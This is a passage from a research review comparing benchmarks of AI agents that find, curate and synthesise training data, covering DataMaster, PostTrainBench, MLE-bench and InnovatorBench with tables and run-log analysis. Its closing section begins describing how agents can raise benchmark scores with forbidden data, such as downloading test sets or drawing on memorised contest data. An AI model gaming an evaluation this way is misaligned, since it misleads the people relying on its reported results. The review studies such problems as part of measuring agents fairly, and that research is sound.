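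With 45 minutes per task, the best of the five agents, Kimi K3, scored only 0.184. The agents targeted the right weaknesses but judged difficulty badly, and only 15% to 25% of their tasks fell in the required difficulty range. DeepSeek V4 Pro, writing tasks for itself, hit the range most often but came last, because seven of its 12 tasks in that range failed the gate. It is easy to get the difficulty right by staying close to the original.

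Kimi K3 scored much higher with 180 minutes than with 45, reaching 0.541. The extra time helped because an agent can find out how hard its task is only by running the target model on it and making changes. The cost of a usable task rose only slightly, from $11.88 to $12.62. The low scores at 45 minutes therefore came more from agents working slowly than from their being unable to do the work.

Six attempts give only a rough measure of difficulty. If the target model solves a task 5% of the time, it has a 26% chance of solving it at least once in six attempts, so some tasks that are far too hard will pass.

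The larger uncertainty is whether tasks with high scores make good training data. Luo and colleagues say they haven't tested this. Liang and colleagues compared many measures that judge a dataset without training on it with the results of training. The best was their own, which measures how closely a dataset resembles a sample from the target field. Its correlation with the results was above 0.70 in mathematics, science and medicine, but no measure worked well for finance or law. Checking tasks for defects and difficulty can therefore remove useless ones without establishing that the rest will improve a model.

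### Discovery, curation and synthesis

Data work involves at least three skills: finding data (discovery), choosing what to train on (curation) and writing new examples (synthesis). An agent could be good at one and bad at another. In the medical example, an agent that is bad at discovery may never learn that the helpline data exists. One that is bad at curation has the data but trains on the wrong part of it, and one that is bad at synthesis fills the training set with new mistakes. The table shows which skills each benchmark covers.

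| Benchmark | Discovery | Curation | Synthesis | How it scores the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curation-Bench | No | Yes, with feedback | Only in the rewriting experiment | Training |
| DataSense-Bench | No | Selection only, without feedback | No | Training |
| RSIBench-Data | Only within permitted sources | Yes | Yes, with much of the text from a fixed model | Training |
| HuDS-Bench | Yes | No | No | Relevance, with training in a separate study |
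| DatasetResearch | Yes | No, o3 converts the data | Yes | Training and similarity to a description |
| DataPrep-Bench | No | Partly | Yes, from supplied texts | Training |
| AutoDataBench | No | No | Yes, one task at a time | Defects, difficulty and weaknesses tested |

A few models appear in more than one of these benchmarks, and their rankings differ from one benchmark to another. DeepSeek V4 Pro's first choices produced the best average score on both DataSense-Bench tests, but it came last in AutoDataBench. GPT-5.6 Sol led on four of the six tests in RSIBench-Data and came second in AutoDataBench, but its first choices in DataSense-Bench did slightly worse than random selection. Choosing data and writing it may be separate skills, but the differences could also be due to chance, because DeepSeek's lead in DataSense-Bench was less than 0.1 points on each test and Sol's shortfall was well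 within the noise. Nobody has yet given the same agents all three jobs with the same model to train and the same final test.

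## The same agents tested with a supplied dataset and without one

Running the same agents on both kinds of benchmark is the direct way to find out whether one predicts the other, but few researchers have done so. Du and colleagues came closest when they tested their own system, DataMaster, and several others on 22 Kaggle contests from MLE-bench, which supplies data, and on PostTrainBench, which doesn't.

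### How DataMaster searches for data

DataMaster works only on the training data, while a fixed program trains the model. It organises its attempts as a tree. The root is the data the system starts with, and every other node is one step the agent takes. Each node inherits the data, files and results of the node above it. At red nodes the agent looks for outside datasets, and at black nodes it builds a training set and tests it.

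Suppose DataMaster were improving the medical classifier. A red node, which doesn't train anything, would write search queries based on the task description and the classifier's mistakes, perhaps for emergencies that don't involve chest pain. It would look at samples of what it found, discard duplicates and forbidden sources, and add the rest to a shared list with notes on their format and size.

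Up to five black nodes would then try different uses of that list. One might add helpline questions to the nurses' 20,000, another might mix in exam questions, and a third might ignore the outside data and clean the original labels. Each black node writes code to load and convert its data. The fixed program then trains a classifier on the result, and the score goes into a shared memory. Later nodes can look up what earlier ones tried, including in other branches. After each result, a controller decides whether to refine the current data or search for more.

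The system can't afford to follow every branch, so it ranks them with a formula borrowed from game-playing programs:

Score(v) = R_v / N_v + c × √(log N_parent / N_v)

N_v is the number of nodes run so far in branch v, R_v is their total reward, and N_parent is the same count for the branch above. A black node's reward is its model's score. A red node gets 0.01 for finishing without an error, and a failed node gets nothing. The first term favours branches that have done well, and the second favours those with few tries. The formula gives a new node an infinite score, so it runs before the system returns to an old branch.

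Suppose branch A has averaged 0.8 over four runs and branch B has averaged 0.6 over two, with seven runs in the branch above them. Early in the search, c, the weight given to trying less-explored branches, is 1.414, so A scores 1.79 and B scores 1.99, and the system tries B again. Later c falls to 0.5, A leads by 1.15 to 1.09, and the system chooses A. In a leaf-identification contest, the five main branches had 23, 6, 3, 2 and 2 nodes at the end of the search.

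### Five systems on both benchmarks

Du and colleagues compared DataMaster with four systems on both benchmarks. Claude Code and Codex are general coding scaffolds. ML-Master 2.0 is designed for machine-learning contests and can change both the data and the training code. DatasetResearcher is the dataset-search system from Li and colleagues' *DatasetResearch*. It only finds data, so Du and colleagues had Claude Code integrate the data into the training program.

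All the systems except Codex used the language model GLM-5, with a limit of 12 hours per task. The contests came from MLE-Bench Lite, the easiest part of MLE-bench, and DataMaster started with training code that already won medals in about eight of the 22. On PostTrainBench, the systems trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and the score is a plain average over the seven tests rather than the official weighted average.

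| System | Contests with a medal, out of 22 | Medal rate (%) | PostTrainBench average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | About 8 | 35.91 | 8.47 |
| Codex | 5 | 22.73 | 18.46 |
| Claude Code | 8 | 36.36 | 11.47 |
| ML-Master 2.0 | 9 | 40.91 | 15.69 |
| DatasetResearcher | 13 | 59.09 | 8.50 |
| DataMaster | 15 | 68.18 | 31.17 |

DataMaster came first on both benchmarks, but the others ranked in nearly the opposite order on one as on the other. Codex won the fewest medals, fewer than the starting code, but came second on PostTrainBench.

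DatasetResearcher showed the opposite pattern. It gained 23 points over the starting code on the Kaggle contests, where it began with a dataset and a working solution, but nothing on PostTrainBench, where it began with neither. Claude Code's own results make this odder, since Claude Code did the conversion work for DatasetResearcher. Adding a dataset search to Claude Code brought five more medals where data was already available, but lowered the average from 11.47 to 8.50 where there was none.

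A dataset search may be more useful to an agent that already has a good dataset, because the agent can try an outside one and drop it if the score falls. An agent with the nurses' questions would lose only some time on a useless collection of forum posts, while an agent without them might have nothing else to train the classifier on. This could explain DatasetResearcher's results, though Du and colleagues didn't test it.

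### Why five systems settle nothing

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. The formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of systems and d is the difference between a system's two ranks. Codex came fifth on the contests and second on PostTrainBench, while DatasetResearcher came second and fifth. The other three have the same rank on both. The squared differences therefore sum to 9 + 9 = 18, and ρ = 1 − 108/120 = 0.1. Leaving out DataMaster, which is the system Du and colleagues set out to promote, gives ρ = 1 − 108/60 = −0.8.

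Four or five systems are too few to establish that results on the two benchmarks are almost unrelated, as the first figure suggests, or that doing well on one predicts doing worse on the other, as the second suggests. If the rankings of four systems were completely unrelated, chance would still produce a correlation of −0.8 or lower one time in six. For five systems with a correlation of 0.1, a rough 95% interval runs from about −0.9 to 0.9. Reliably detecting a true correlation of 0.5 would take about 30 systems.

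All the disagreement comes from Codex and DatasetResearcher. Without those two, the remaining three systems have exactly the same order on both benchmarks.

### Problems with the comparison

Codex is also the system Du and colleagues treated most differently. It ran on GPT-5.2-Codex instead of GLM-5, and they copied its PostTrainBench score from Rank and colleagues' original results. They did this because Codex with GLM-5.1 often used up its token limit and stopped early. But the agents in the original tests had ten hours and no starting code, whereas Du and colleagues allowed 12 hours and list the training script as fixed.

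The function-calling scores don't seem comparable either. In the original tests, the four base models averaged 1.5% on function calling, so none of them can have scored above 6%. Du and colleagues report 22.56% for one of the same four models, so they must have run or scored the test differently. The change of language model might explain Codex's high rank, but the difference in function-calling scores doesn't, because Codex stays second over the other six tests, with 14.8 against 13.1 for ML-Master.

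Du and colleagues list a PostTrainBench score of 15.69 for ML-Master in their main table. However, they say in the appendix that they did not evaluate ML-Master on that benchmark "due to implementation constraints", so it's unclear what the score represents.

The contest ranking is also uncertain. With 22 contests, a medal rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 points, and only one medal separates Claude Code from ML-Master. The PostTrainBench comparison used one small base model instead of the usual four. In the original tests, GPT-5.1 Codex Max's function-calling results varied enormously between base models, so a different base model could easily have changed the order.

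The contest rules also helped DataMaster more than its rivals. It is credited with a medal if the best submission anywhere in its tree earns one, and a tree had about 15 black nodes on average. If test scores decided which submission was best, DataMaster had about 15 chances at each medal. This could make a large difference, because Chan and colleagues found that counting the best of eight attempts doubled o1-preview's medal rate.

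DataMaster also ran much longer, using 719 minutes per contest, nearly the whole 12 hours, while Claude Code stopped after 128 minutes and DatasetResearcher after 72. Some of DataMaster's lead on the contests may come from this extra time, but running longer isn't enough by itself, since ML-Master ran for 670 minutes and won only nine medals.

Most of DataMaster's improvements on the contests were small. Du and colleagues measured each one against the gap between the median human score and the gold-medal score. DataMaster closed the whole gap in a birdsong recognition contest, but the median across the 17 contests they analysed was only 8%. The headline score is based on medals, so some small improvements raise it sharply, whereas the PostTrainBench average counts every point equally.

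### How much outside data helped on the Kaggle contests

The contests came with data, but DataMaster could also search for more. Du and colleagues therefore compared agents that had a supplied dataset plus outside data with agents that had only outside data. They did not test agents limited to the supplied files.

One of their experiments partly fills the gap. They switched off parts of DataMaster in turn and ran each version on ten of the contests:

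| Version | Medals at the start | Medals at the end | Gold medals at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| No outside search | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| No black nodes | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| No memory | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Without outside search, the medal rate fell from 90% to 80%, a difference of one contest. This is well within the noise, since the versions already differed by one medal at the start, before any search. DataMaster seems to have won most of its extra medals by making better use of the files it already had. If so, its contest score is closer to a normal supplied-dataset result than the rules would lead a reader to expect.

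DatasetResearcher's result suggests the opposite, because it won five more medals than Claude Code and added only the search for outside data. The two results don't strictly conflict, since they come from different systems and partly different contests, but the value of outside data in these contests remains unclear.

Without the memory, the agent succeeded in four fewer contests, which erased the whole gain. Removing the outside search did much less harm. A record of what has already failed is useful whether or not the agent has to find its data, so an improvement of this kind could raise scores on both benchmarks.

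Du and colleagues also varied how much working code DataMaster received. In the main test it got only the model and training code, and had to write the code that loads and prepares the data. When they supplied that code too, the starting solutions won ten medals instead of about eight, but DataMaster's final total rose only from 15 to 16. DataMaster could apparently make up for most of the missing code, as long as it had the data.

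### The same data with different training

The main table also includes DataFlex, a training framework that adjusts the mix and weight of examples while the model trains. DataFlex can't look for data, so Du and colleagues supplied it with the best dataset that DataMaster had put together for PostTrainBench.

| Test | Untrained model (%) | DataFlex (%) | DataMaster (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 9.0 | 48.4 | 49.4 |
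| Graduate-level science | 18.8 | 28.8 | 31.0 |
| Function calling | 22.6 | 22.6 | 34.3 |
| Programming | 8.5 | 25.6 | 43.3 |
| Health advice | 0.0 | 6.2 | 34.9 |
| Creative writing | 0.5 | 2.1 | 21.9 |
| Competition mathematics | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Average | 8.5 | 19.1 | 31.2 |

The two systems had the same data, so the 12-point gap must come from how each system used the data in training, or from luck in choosing DataMaster's best run. The gap therefore doesn't support Du and colleagues' conclusion that "data curation quality matters more than training-time scheduling alone".

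The data helped DataFlex nearly as much as DataMaster on school mathematics and science, but hardly at all on health advice and writing. An agent could evidently find excellent data for those last two tests and still score badly because of how it trains the model, so a low PostTrainBench score is poor evidence of bad data. This fits the idea from earlier in the report that data skill and modelling skill multiply, at least on some tasks.

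The choice of language model made a similar difference. DataMaster, a scaffold designed for data work, averaged about 30% on PostTrainBench with GLM-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Qwen3.5-Plus, but only 14.6% with GPT-5.4, which used its tools far less at each step.

### PostTrainBench with the datasets already downloaded

If finding data is what holds agents back on PostTrainBench, their scores should rise when they are given the data. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, although their main aim was to train better agents. Before the agents started, the researchers downloaded the datasets on PostTrainBench's official resource list, along with Hugging Face resources that other agents had used in published runs.

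The agents therefore began with datasets that others had already found worth using. They still had to choose among them, clean them and decide how to train, and they could still download more. In the medical example, the agent would have the helpline questions, exam questions and forum posts on its disk, but no guidance on which to use.

The table compares these runs with results from the public leaderboard. Gao and colleagues give the official score for GPT-5.5 under version 1.1 of the rules, and *TrainExplorer* reprints public scores for all three models.

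| Model | Public result | With downloaded datasets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 19.00 | 26.21 | +7.21 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.23 | 27.80 | +0.57 |
| GLM-5.2 | 31.70 | 29.52 | −2.18 |

Only GPT-5.4 improved clearly, and the data probably isn't the reason. Gao and colleagues ran every agent with AutoTrainess, the structured training tools described earlier, while the public score came from Codex without them. *TrainExplorer* reports that GPT-5.4 had already scored 26.94 with AutoTrainess in that system's original tests, slightly more than with the downloaded datasets. The tools could therefore account for the whole gain.

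GPT-5.5's average gain of about half a point is too small to be meaningful. Its scores rose by five points on Qwen3-4B and by one on Qwen3-1.7B, but fell by one on SmolLM3 and by nearly three on Gemma. These changes are larger than their average, and there is no obvious reason why having the datasets on disk would help one base model and hurt another.

It would be tempting to conclude that finding data is easy on PostTrainBench. That may well be true, because the tests cover popular subjects with well-known public datasets, and an agent that already knows the names of those datasets saves only a few minutes when someone else downloads them. But Gao and colleagues changed several other things at the same time:

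- **Scaffold.** AutoTrainess may have raised all three scores. GLM-5.2 also moved from Claude Code to Codex, which may suit it less.
- **Computing power.** The agents trained on a weaker GPU than the official H100, so ten hours bought less training.
- **Effort.** GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 ran at medium reasoning effort, while GLM-5.2 ran at the maximum.
- **Web search.** Models that the researchers hosted themselves couldn't use Codex's search tool, although they could still reach the internet.

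For example, the slower chip could have cancelled out a real benefit from the datasets. To settle the question, someone would have to run the same agent with the same tools and hardware, once with the datasets on disk and once without.

The weaker agents give clearer evidence. Before any extra training, Qwen3.5-9B scored 7.72 with all those datasets available, barely above the untrained base models' 7.53. It completed at least one training run in only 10 of the 28 tasks. The larger Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did so in 15 and scored 13.08. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 36.36 with access to the same datasets.

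The main obstacle for the two Qwen models was getting a training job to run at all. Supplying data does little to help an agent at that level, and the agent would probably also rank low on a benchmark such as MLE-bench, which requires working training code too. The choice of data can make more difference for agents that already train reliably.

### Building a dataset compared with other research tasks

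*InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests the same agents on 20 tasks taken from published papers, covering several kinds of AI research. Some tasks involve building a dataset, while others supply the data. A score of about 0 means no improvement on a simple baseline, and about 80 means matching the reference solution from the source paper.

Four tasks require the agent to find or write training data and then train Llama-3.1-8B on it. One needs medical texts in both English and Tamil, and another needs questions like those in the American medical licensing exam. Agents had internet access for these and for the five data-augmentation tasks, which start from supplied data. Wu and colleagues turned off the web tools for all other tasks.

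| Model | Building a dataset (4 tasks) | Filtering data (3) | Augmenting data (5) | Designing losses and rewards (5) | Building scaffolds (3) | All except building a dataset (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.5 | 30.9 | 22.7 | 12.4 | 36.6 | 23.6 |
| GLM-4.5 | 15.3 | 5.2 | 25.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 11.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 14.0 | 7.4 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 60.1 | 13.0 |

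Claude Sonnet 4 ranks first both at building datasets and on the other 16 tasks combined. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.4. Most of the disagreement comes from GPT-5, which ranks last at building datasets but second on the other tasks. Its high average on those tasks comes almost entirely from two scaffold tasks, in which the agent writes software around an existing model and does no training. Without the three scaffold tasks, the agents rank in the same order on the remaining 13 as they do at building datasets.

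The agreement is encouraging, but it comes from only four models, and two unrelated rankings of four models would match one time in 24. It also doesn't hold for some kinds of task. GLM-4.5 came second at building datasets and last at filtering them. Claude's large lead in filtering depends on one task, choosing 800 mathematics problems from 10,000, on which it scored 81 and no other model scored more than 5.

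The rankings may agree as well as they do because an agent that runs experiments poorly, for example by not waiting for a training job, will do badly whether it is given data or has to find it. On the loss and reward tasks, Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5 fell into a rapid loop of actions once training began and then stopped too early. It scored zero on three of the four dataset-building tasks, possibly for a similar reason.

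Wu and colleagues report that all the models did better on data tasks than on designing losses and rewards. They suggest this is because a dataset on the right topic usually helps a little, while a small mistake in a loss function can ruin a training run. GPT-5's score of zero for augmentation is an exception. Scores are also hard to compare across tasks, because each task has its own baseline and reference solution.

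In another experiment, Wu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a hint describing the original researchers' solution. Its average for loss design rose from 13.0 to 22.7, but its average for building datasets fell from 25.5 to 15.2. They think the agent had trouble coding the more complicated method in the hint. Knowing what good data should look like apparently wasn't enough to produce it, though with only three or four tasks per group, much of the change could be due to chance. All four models tested are from 2025, and current agents handle long training jobs far better.

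A fairer test would keep the task the same and change only whether the agent knows where the data is. Du and colleagues count KramaBench, which tests agents on analysing large collections of files, among the benchmarks whose data sources are given in advance. At most, it could test whether an agent finds the right file in a supplied collection, which is much easier than judging the data available on the open web.

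### Both kinds of benchmark in one system card

AI companies are well placed to make this comparison because they run many benchmarks on the same models before a release. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 covers both MLE-Bench Revised and PostTrainBench Lite. The two tests are more similar than one would expect from their names.

On PostTrainBench Lite, the agent gets five hours, an H100, internet access and a store of Hugging Face datasets that OpenAI has already downloaded. As in Gao and colleagues' runs, it mainly has to choose data rather than find it. The 12 tasks use three base models and four of the seven tests (the two mathematics tests, the programming test and the function-calling test). They leave out the health and writing tests, on which DataFlex and DataMaster differed most when given the same data.

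MLE-Bench Revised has 72 problems with competition data, some of them from contests held in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI lets agents make up to three submissions and see their test scores, which the original MLE-bench doesn't allow. This makes the revised benchmark more like PostTrainBench, where agents can test their models on the target benchmark throughout the run.

The two benchmarks define their scores differently. On PostTrainBench Lite, each task's score is the share of the gap between the base model and the official assistant that the agent closed, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. On MLE-Bench Revised, OpenAI first uses a more powerful set-up with extra computing time to produce a range of good solutions, then reports where the agent's solution would rank among them, so 50% means matching the middle of that range. Equal scores on the two tests don't show that a model is equally good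 at both, so only the order of the models can be compared.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller Terra beat GPT-5.5 on PostTrainBench Lite at choosing training data and running experiments. But it says they "often collapse to a narrow set of strategies" and can't yet reliably carry out a full training plan for different models and goals. This resembles the behavior of the Curation-Bench agents that kept adjusting the same proportions, even though agents on PostTrainBench Lite could also change their training methods.

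Lite seems to be a reasonable stand-in for the full PostTrainBench. Gao and colleagues ran six existing models, from Qwen3.5-9B to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on both versions, and the models ranked in the same order. But neither version tested much data discovery in those runs, because the data was already downloaded.

Even a perfect match between the two rankings in OpenAI's card would be weak evidence that skill with supplied data carries over to finding data. The models are successive releases from one company, and newer ones tend to be better at almost everything. A more useful comparison would include models of similar general ability that differ in how well they work with data.

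## What agents do during the runs

Run logs are more informative than final scores because they list the commands an agent ran and often how long each one took.

### Claude Opus 4.5's run on HumanEval

Rank and colleagues publish a condensed log of the run in which Claude Opus 4.5 trained Gemma 3 4B to write Python functions. The run cost $4.62 in fees for the agent's model. The table lists the main steps and marks those that would have been unnecessary with a clean, supplied dataset.

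| Turns | What the agent did | Still needed with a supplied dataset? |
|---|---|---|
| 1–11 | Listed seven tasks, checked the clock and the GPU, tested the untrained model (0 of 20 correct) | Yes |
| 17–26 | Searched the web for a dataset | No |
| 17–26 | Wrote a filter to remove HumanEval's problems from the data | No |
| 17–26 | Wrote the training script | Yes |
| 35–42 | Started training on 203,178 examples, which timed out | Yes |
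| 43–54 | Cut the data to 20,000 examples and trained again | Yes |
| 66–80 | Traced an error to a missing file, downloaded it and scored 28.7% | Yes |
| 87–104 | Trained on 30,000 examples and scored 37.3% | Yes |

Everything the agent did before the first training job, including the search, the filter, the first test and the training script, took about 20 minutes. That job timed out after 5 hours and 43 minutes, which left the agent 3 hours and 57 minutes.

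The search was also easy because the agent's query already named a dataset, Magicoder OSS-Instruct, so the agent was looking up something it remembered. An agent can't do this for a task with no well-known dataset. The condensed log doesn't show the agent comparing datasets.

The filter rejected any training example that defined a function whose name was on the agent's list of HumanEval function names. The list had more than 70 names, but HumanEval has 164 problems, so the filter may have missed many of them. It would also have missed a copied problem with a new function name.

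The agent's most damaging mistake was letting its first training job use up more than half of a run limited to ten hours. At the speed it was going, the job would have needed about 15 hours, which the agent could have worked out from the progress bar within minutes. This mistake had nothing to do with finding data, and an agent with a supplied set of 203,178 examples could easily make it too. The last improvement, from 43 correct answers to 56 on 150 problems, came when the agent used 30,000 examples instead of 20,000 and went through them twice instead of once.

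In this run, letting the agent choose its data added at most 20 minutes of work to nine hours of engineering. The search would probably take longer for a subject less popular than Python.

### Training methods and early stopping

Every agent that Rank and colleagues studied relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. Only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, and always after a round of fine-tuning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used reinforcement learning in 33% of tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%, on tests where a program can check the answer. Otherwise, the agents kept the same basic method and worked on the data, its format and the training settings. Opus 4.6 typically wrote three to eight versions of its training script, sometimes more, while GPT-5.3 Codex wrote one or two.

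*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses 1,338 PostTrainBench runs. It counts a training experiment only if a command began to change the model's parameters. By this count, agents trained nothing in 438 runs, about a third, and averaged nearly six experiments per run in the other 900. The paper calls the agents "reliable executors", which describes their behaviour in those 900 runs much better than in the full set.

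Agents rarely changed their approach once training had begun. Of 3,557 pairs of consecutive experiments, only 74 (2.1%) differed in the training algorithm, the type of data source or the sequence of training stages. The initial training method depended more on the agent than on the task. Agents in Claude Code began 72% of their runs with fine-tuning that adjusts all of the model's parameters, while agents in Codex began 90% of theirs with a method that uses less compute and trains only a small number of parameters.

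Lim and colleagues sort strategies by broad type of data source, such as curated, self-generated or mixed. An agent that replaced forum posts with helpline questions would probably count as having kept the same strategy, so the 2.1% figure doesn't mean that agents almost never changed datasets.

In a further experiment on three of the tests, Lim and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a journal for its results, a library of training advice and a second agent that diagnosed its models. Its average score rose from 33.3 to 48.6. None of these aids searches for datasets, so the agent probably improved by running its experiments better, which should also help an agent with supplied data.

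The main agent followed all 22 of the second agent's suggestions about details such as settings and output format, but none of the 21 that called for a different strategy, such as a switch to reinforcement learning. When the researchers copied a run partway through and told the agent to switch to a named alternative, the copy scored higher than the original run on all three tests, by up to 17 points. Asking the agent to reconsider without naming an alternative changed nothing. The researchers tried only one such switch per test and chose both the moment and the alternative, so the experiment shows that the agent had missed a better option, but not that switching usually helps.

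Many agents also stopped long before the time limit. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex usually finished within two or three hours, and GPT-5.3 Codex at medium reasoning effort averaged 53 minutes. Rank and colleagues found that longer runs tended to score higher within each scaffold, but GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored lower at high effort (17.2 in five and a half hours) than at medium effort (19.7 in about four hours).

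An agent that stops with eight hours left could have searched for data far longer at no cost to its training.

### Larger models as teachers

An agent can also get training data by having a larger model write answers for the small one to imitate, a method called distillation. PostTrainBench allows this if the larger model runs on the agent's own machine. Gao and colleagues counted how often agents did it across the 28 tasks:

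| Agent's model | Runs with a larger teacher | Target tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 | Not listed |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 10 | Six on health advice or creative writing, the rest on science, programming or competition mathematics |

In the official runs, Claude Fable 5 also used teacher models, but only for the health advice and creative writing tests. In both tests, another language model grades long answers, so there is no short correct answer to copy from a dataset. But a stronger model can produce suitable answers to almost any prompt.

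Gao and colleagues warn that distillation may be a fairly simple way to raise scores. The agent still has to choose a teacher model, write prompts and discard bad answers, but much of the quality comes from the teacher. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored highest of the models they ran, and its use of teachers may be part of the reason. They didn't rerun it without teachers, so the size of the effect is unknown.

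GPT-5.4 seems to write little of its own training data. *AutoTrainess* (2026), the paper on the structured training tools, reports that GPT-5.4 explicitly rewrote or augmented its data only four times in all the runs examined. More often, it either chose examples that resembled the test or narrowed the mix of data.

### How DataMaster divides its work

DataMaster records searching and data-building as separate steps, so both are easy to count. Du and colleagues report the following averages for its runs on 22 Kaggle contests. The totals are calculated by multiplying these averages.

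| | Search steps | Data-building steps |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 641 | 340 |
| Average model cost | $0.021 | $0.062 |
| Total model cost | $13 | $21 |
| Average time | 21 minutes | 51 minutes |
| Total time | 228 hours | 287 hours |
| Most common kind of tool use | Search (49.5%) | Shell commands (51.8%) |

Search makes up about a third of all tool use, assuming that data-building steps involve no searching. Du and colleagues give two different averages for the number of tool calls per step, which result in shares of 33% and 35%.

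Agents averaged 67 search steps and 22 data-building steps in text-classification contests, but took about equal numbers of each in contests that required converting one sequence into another.

All these contests came with training data, so the counts don't show how DataMaster would divide its work on PostTrainBench. DataMaster also searches because its designers built it to. Search accounted for nearly two thirds of its steps and 39% of its model costs, but with search switched off it won only one fewer medal in ten contests. Heavy searching is therefore poor evidence that the search was useful.

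### What agents do on MLE-bench

Two 2026 studies examine agents' work on MLE-bench contests, though neither measures the hours spent on each activity. For *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) had a language model label the techniques in snapshots of agents' code from ten contests. Two of the three main scaffolds let the agent's language model direct its own search. Agents in those two began with a balanced mix of data preparation, feature engineering (computing new inputs from the supplied ones), model design and training, and later concentrated on ensembling (combining the predictions of several models).

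What agents did also depended on the task. Feature engineering was the most common category in the contests on atoms and H&M purchases, and ensembling was the most common in a contest on pet adoption.

None of the study's 13 categories covers finding data. Only 0.02% of the labels fell under "other", so either agents hardly ever looked for outside data or the labelling model put such searches in another category, such as data preparation.

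Pseudo-labelling was the closest the agents came to making new data. In a contest on tweets, an agent used its own models to label the test tweets, then trained on them as well. A second round of labelling, combined with longer training, raised its validation score from 0.7199 to 0.7212. This method adds training examples without any search, because the benchmark supplies the tweets.

Agents on MLE-bench also settle on an approach early. In a contest to identify whales from photographs, one agent settled on its overall design within the first 17 of 80 snapshots. It spent the other 63 trying different image models, higher resolutions, new thresholds and ensembles.

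*TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with people by counting the edits between saved versions of their code. The agents were GPT-5.4 mini in two scaffolds, Codex and MLEvolve, run on seven contests, and the human data were 430 public histories of entries. People changed direction in 25% of edits, for example by choosing a new type of model or a new way of validating it. Codex did so in 9% and MLEvolve in 58%, but MLEvolve's changes led to about as many losses as gains. The best human entrants returned to an earlier approach in 9% of the versions where this was possible. Codex did so once in all its runs, and MLEvolve never did.

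Codex often combined models into ensembles, but not very usefully. In 78% of its ensemble edits, it only reweighted models it already had. When people did this, their next version was less likely than usual to improve, and it was more likely to improve when they added or changed a model. Codex averaged validation results over several splits of the data at least as often as people did, but both scaffolds reran unchanged code to check a result far less often than people did.

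GPT-5.4 mini is a small model, and the human histories cover weeks of work, so stronger agents may behave differently. Yan and colleagues also discarded agent runs that used data from after a contest's deadline, which may have excluded some cases where agents searched for outside data.

Agents that keep reweighting the same models are searching narrowly, like the Curation-Bench agents that kept adjusting the same data mix. Agents do this whether or not the benchmark supplies the data, so one that searched more widely might improve on both kinds of benchmark. Skill at ensembling seems less likely to carry over to PostTrainBench, where agents must submit a single model. They can merge several trained versions into one, as GPT-5.4 sometimes did, but they can't combine the predictions of unrelated models.

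### How much of the gain comes from output format

A PostTrainBench score can rise without better data discovery, because almost any dataset with suitably formatted answers can teach a base model the right format. In one of GPT-5.4's runs on graduate-level science, *AutoTrainess* attributes the early gains to multiple-choice science questions and to keeping the test's answer format. Gao and colleagues likewise found that early gains usually came from correcting the format, including the marker that ends a model's output. In a sample of 100 runs on other training tasks, 23 produced models that failed to stop properly because the agent had mishandled this marker, and 22 used too little training data.

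The model's score on the science test rose from 18.75% to 31.02% as DataMaster added science, reasoning and medical exam questions. But random guessing would score 25%, so about half of the gain only brought the model up to chance.

Testing a base model with worked examples in the prompt gives a rough measure of how much it can already do. The table compares Rank and colleagues' results from such tests, weighted as in PostTrainBench, with Gao and colleagues' results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

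| Base model | Untrained, fixed prompts | Untrained, worked examples | Trained by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Share of the gain available from better prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 14.3 | 28.6 | 35.6 | 67% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.7 | 18.4 | 34.3 | 43% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.5 | 14.9 | 40.7 | 29% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4.6 | 10.3 | 34.9 | 19% |

The objection is strong for Qwen3-4B, where better prompts alone give two thirds of the gain. It looks much weaker for Gemma, but worked examples don't fix every problem with format. Even with them, Gemma scored only 0.5% on HumanEval. After a failed training job, Opus 4.5 raised that score to 37.3% in less than four hours of further work. Gemma may already have known a good deal of Python. Worked examples also leave the base models at 1.7% on function calling, which mostly tests whether a command is exactly right. Format therefore probably accounts for more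 of the gain than the table suggests.

Matching training data to the test's format is part of data curation, and agents can get it wrong. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), a related benchmark, GLM 5.3 trained a model mostly on complete programs that read typed input. The test required completed functions, and the model produced no code blocks. An agent can avoid this by reading the test and converting its data to match, without finding a better source.

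The choice of data source may matter more once the format is right. In one run on school mathematics, an agent trained by Gao and colleagues chose two well-known datasets, MetaMathQA and OpenMathInstruct-2, then improved its model further by filtering them and training at a lower learning rate. Gao and colleagues call the choice of dataset crucial, but they didn't repeat the run with other datasets and the same training.

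## Leaked test data and broken rules when agents can fetch data

An agent can also raise its score with data that the rules forbid. If the benchmark supplies the data and the agent can't go online, it is limited to what its language model has memorized about the task and any answers left in the files by mistake. If the agent has to find its own data, it may be able to download the test set.

### Remembered contests on MLE-bench

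All the contests in MLE-bench are public, and in the most popular discussion posts about them, winners typically explain their methods. A language model's training data may include those posts and perhaps the contest data too. When Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4's base model the first few rows of Kaggle's well-known Titanic dataset, it reproduced several more.

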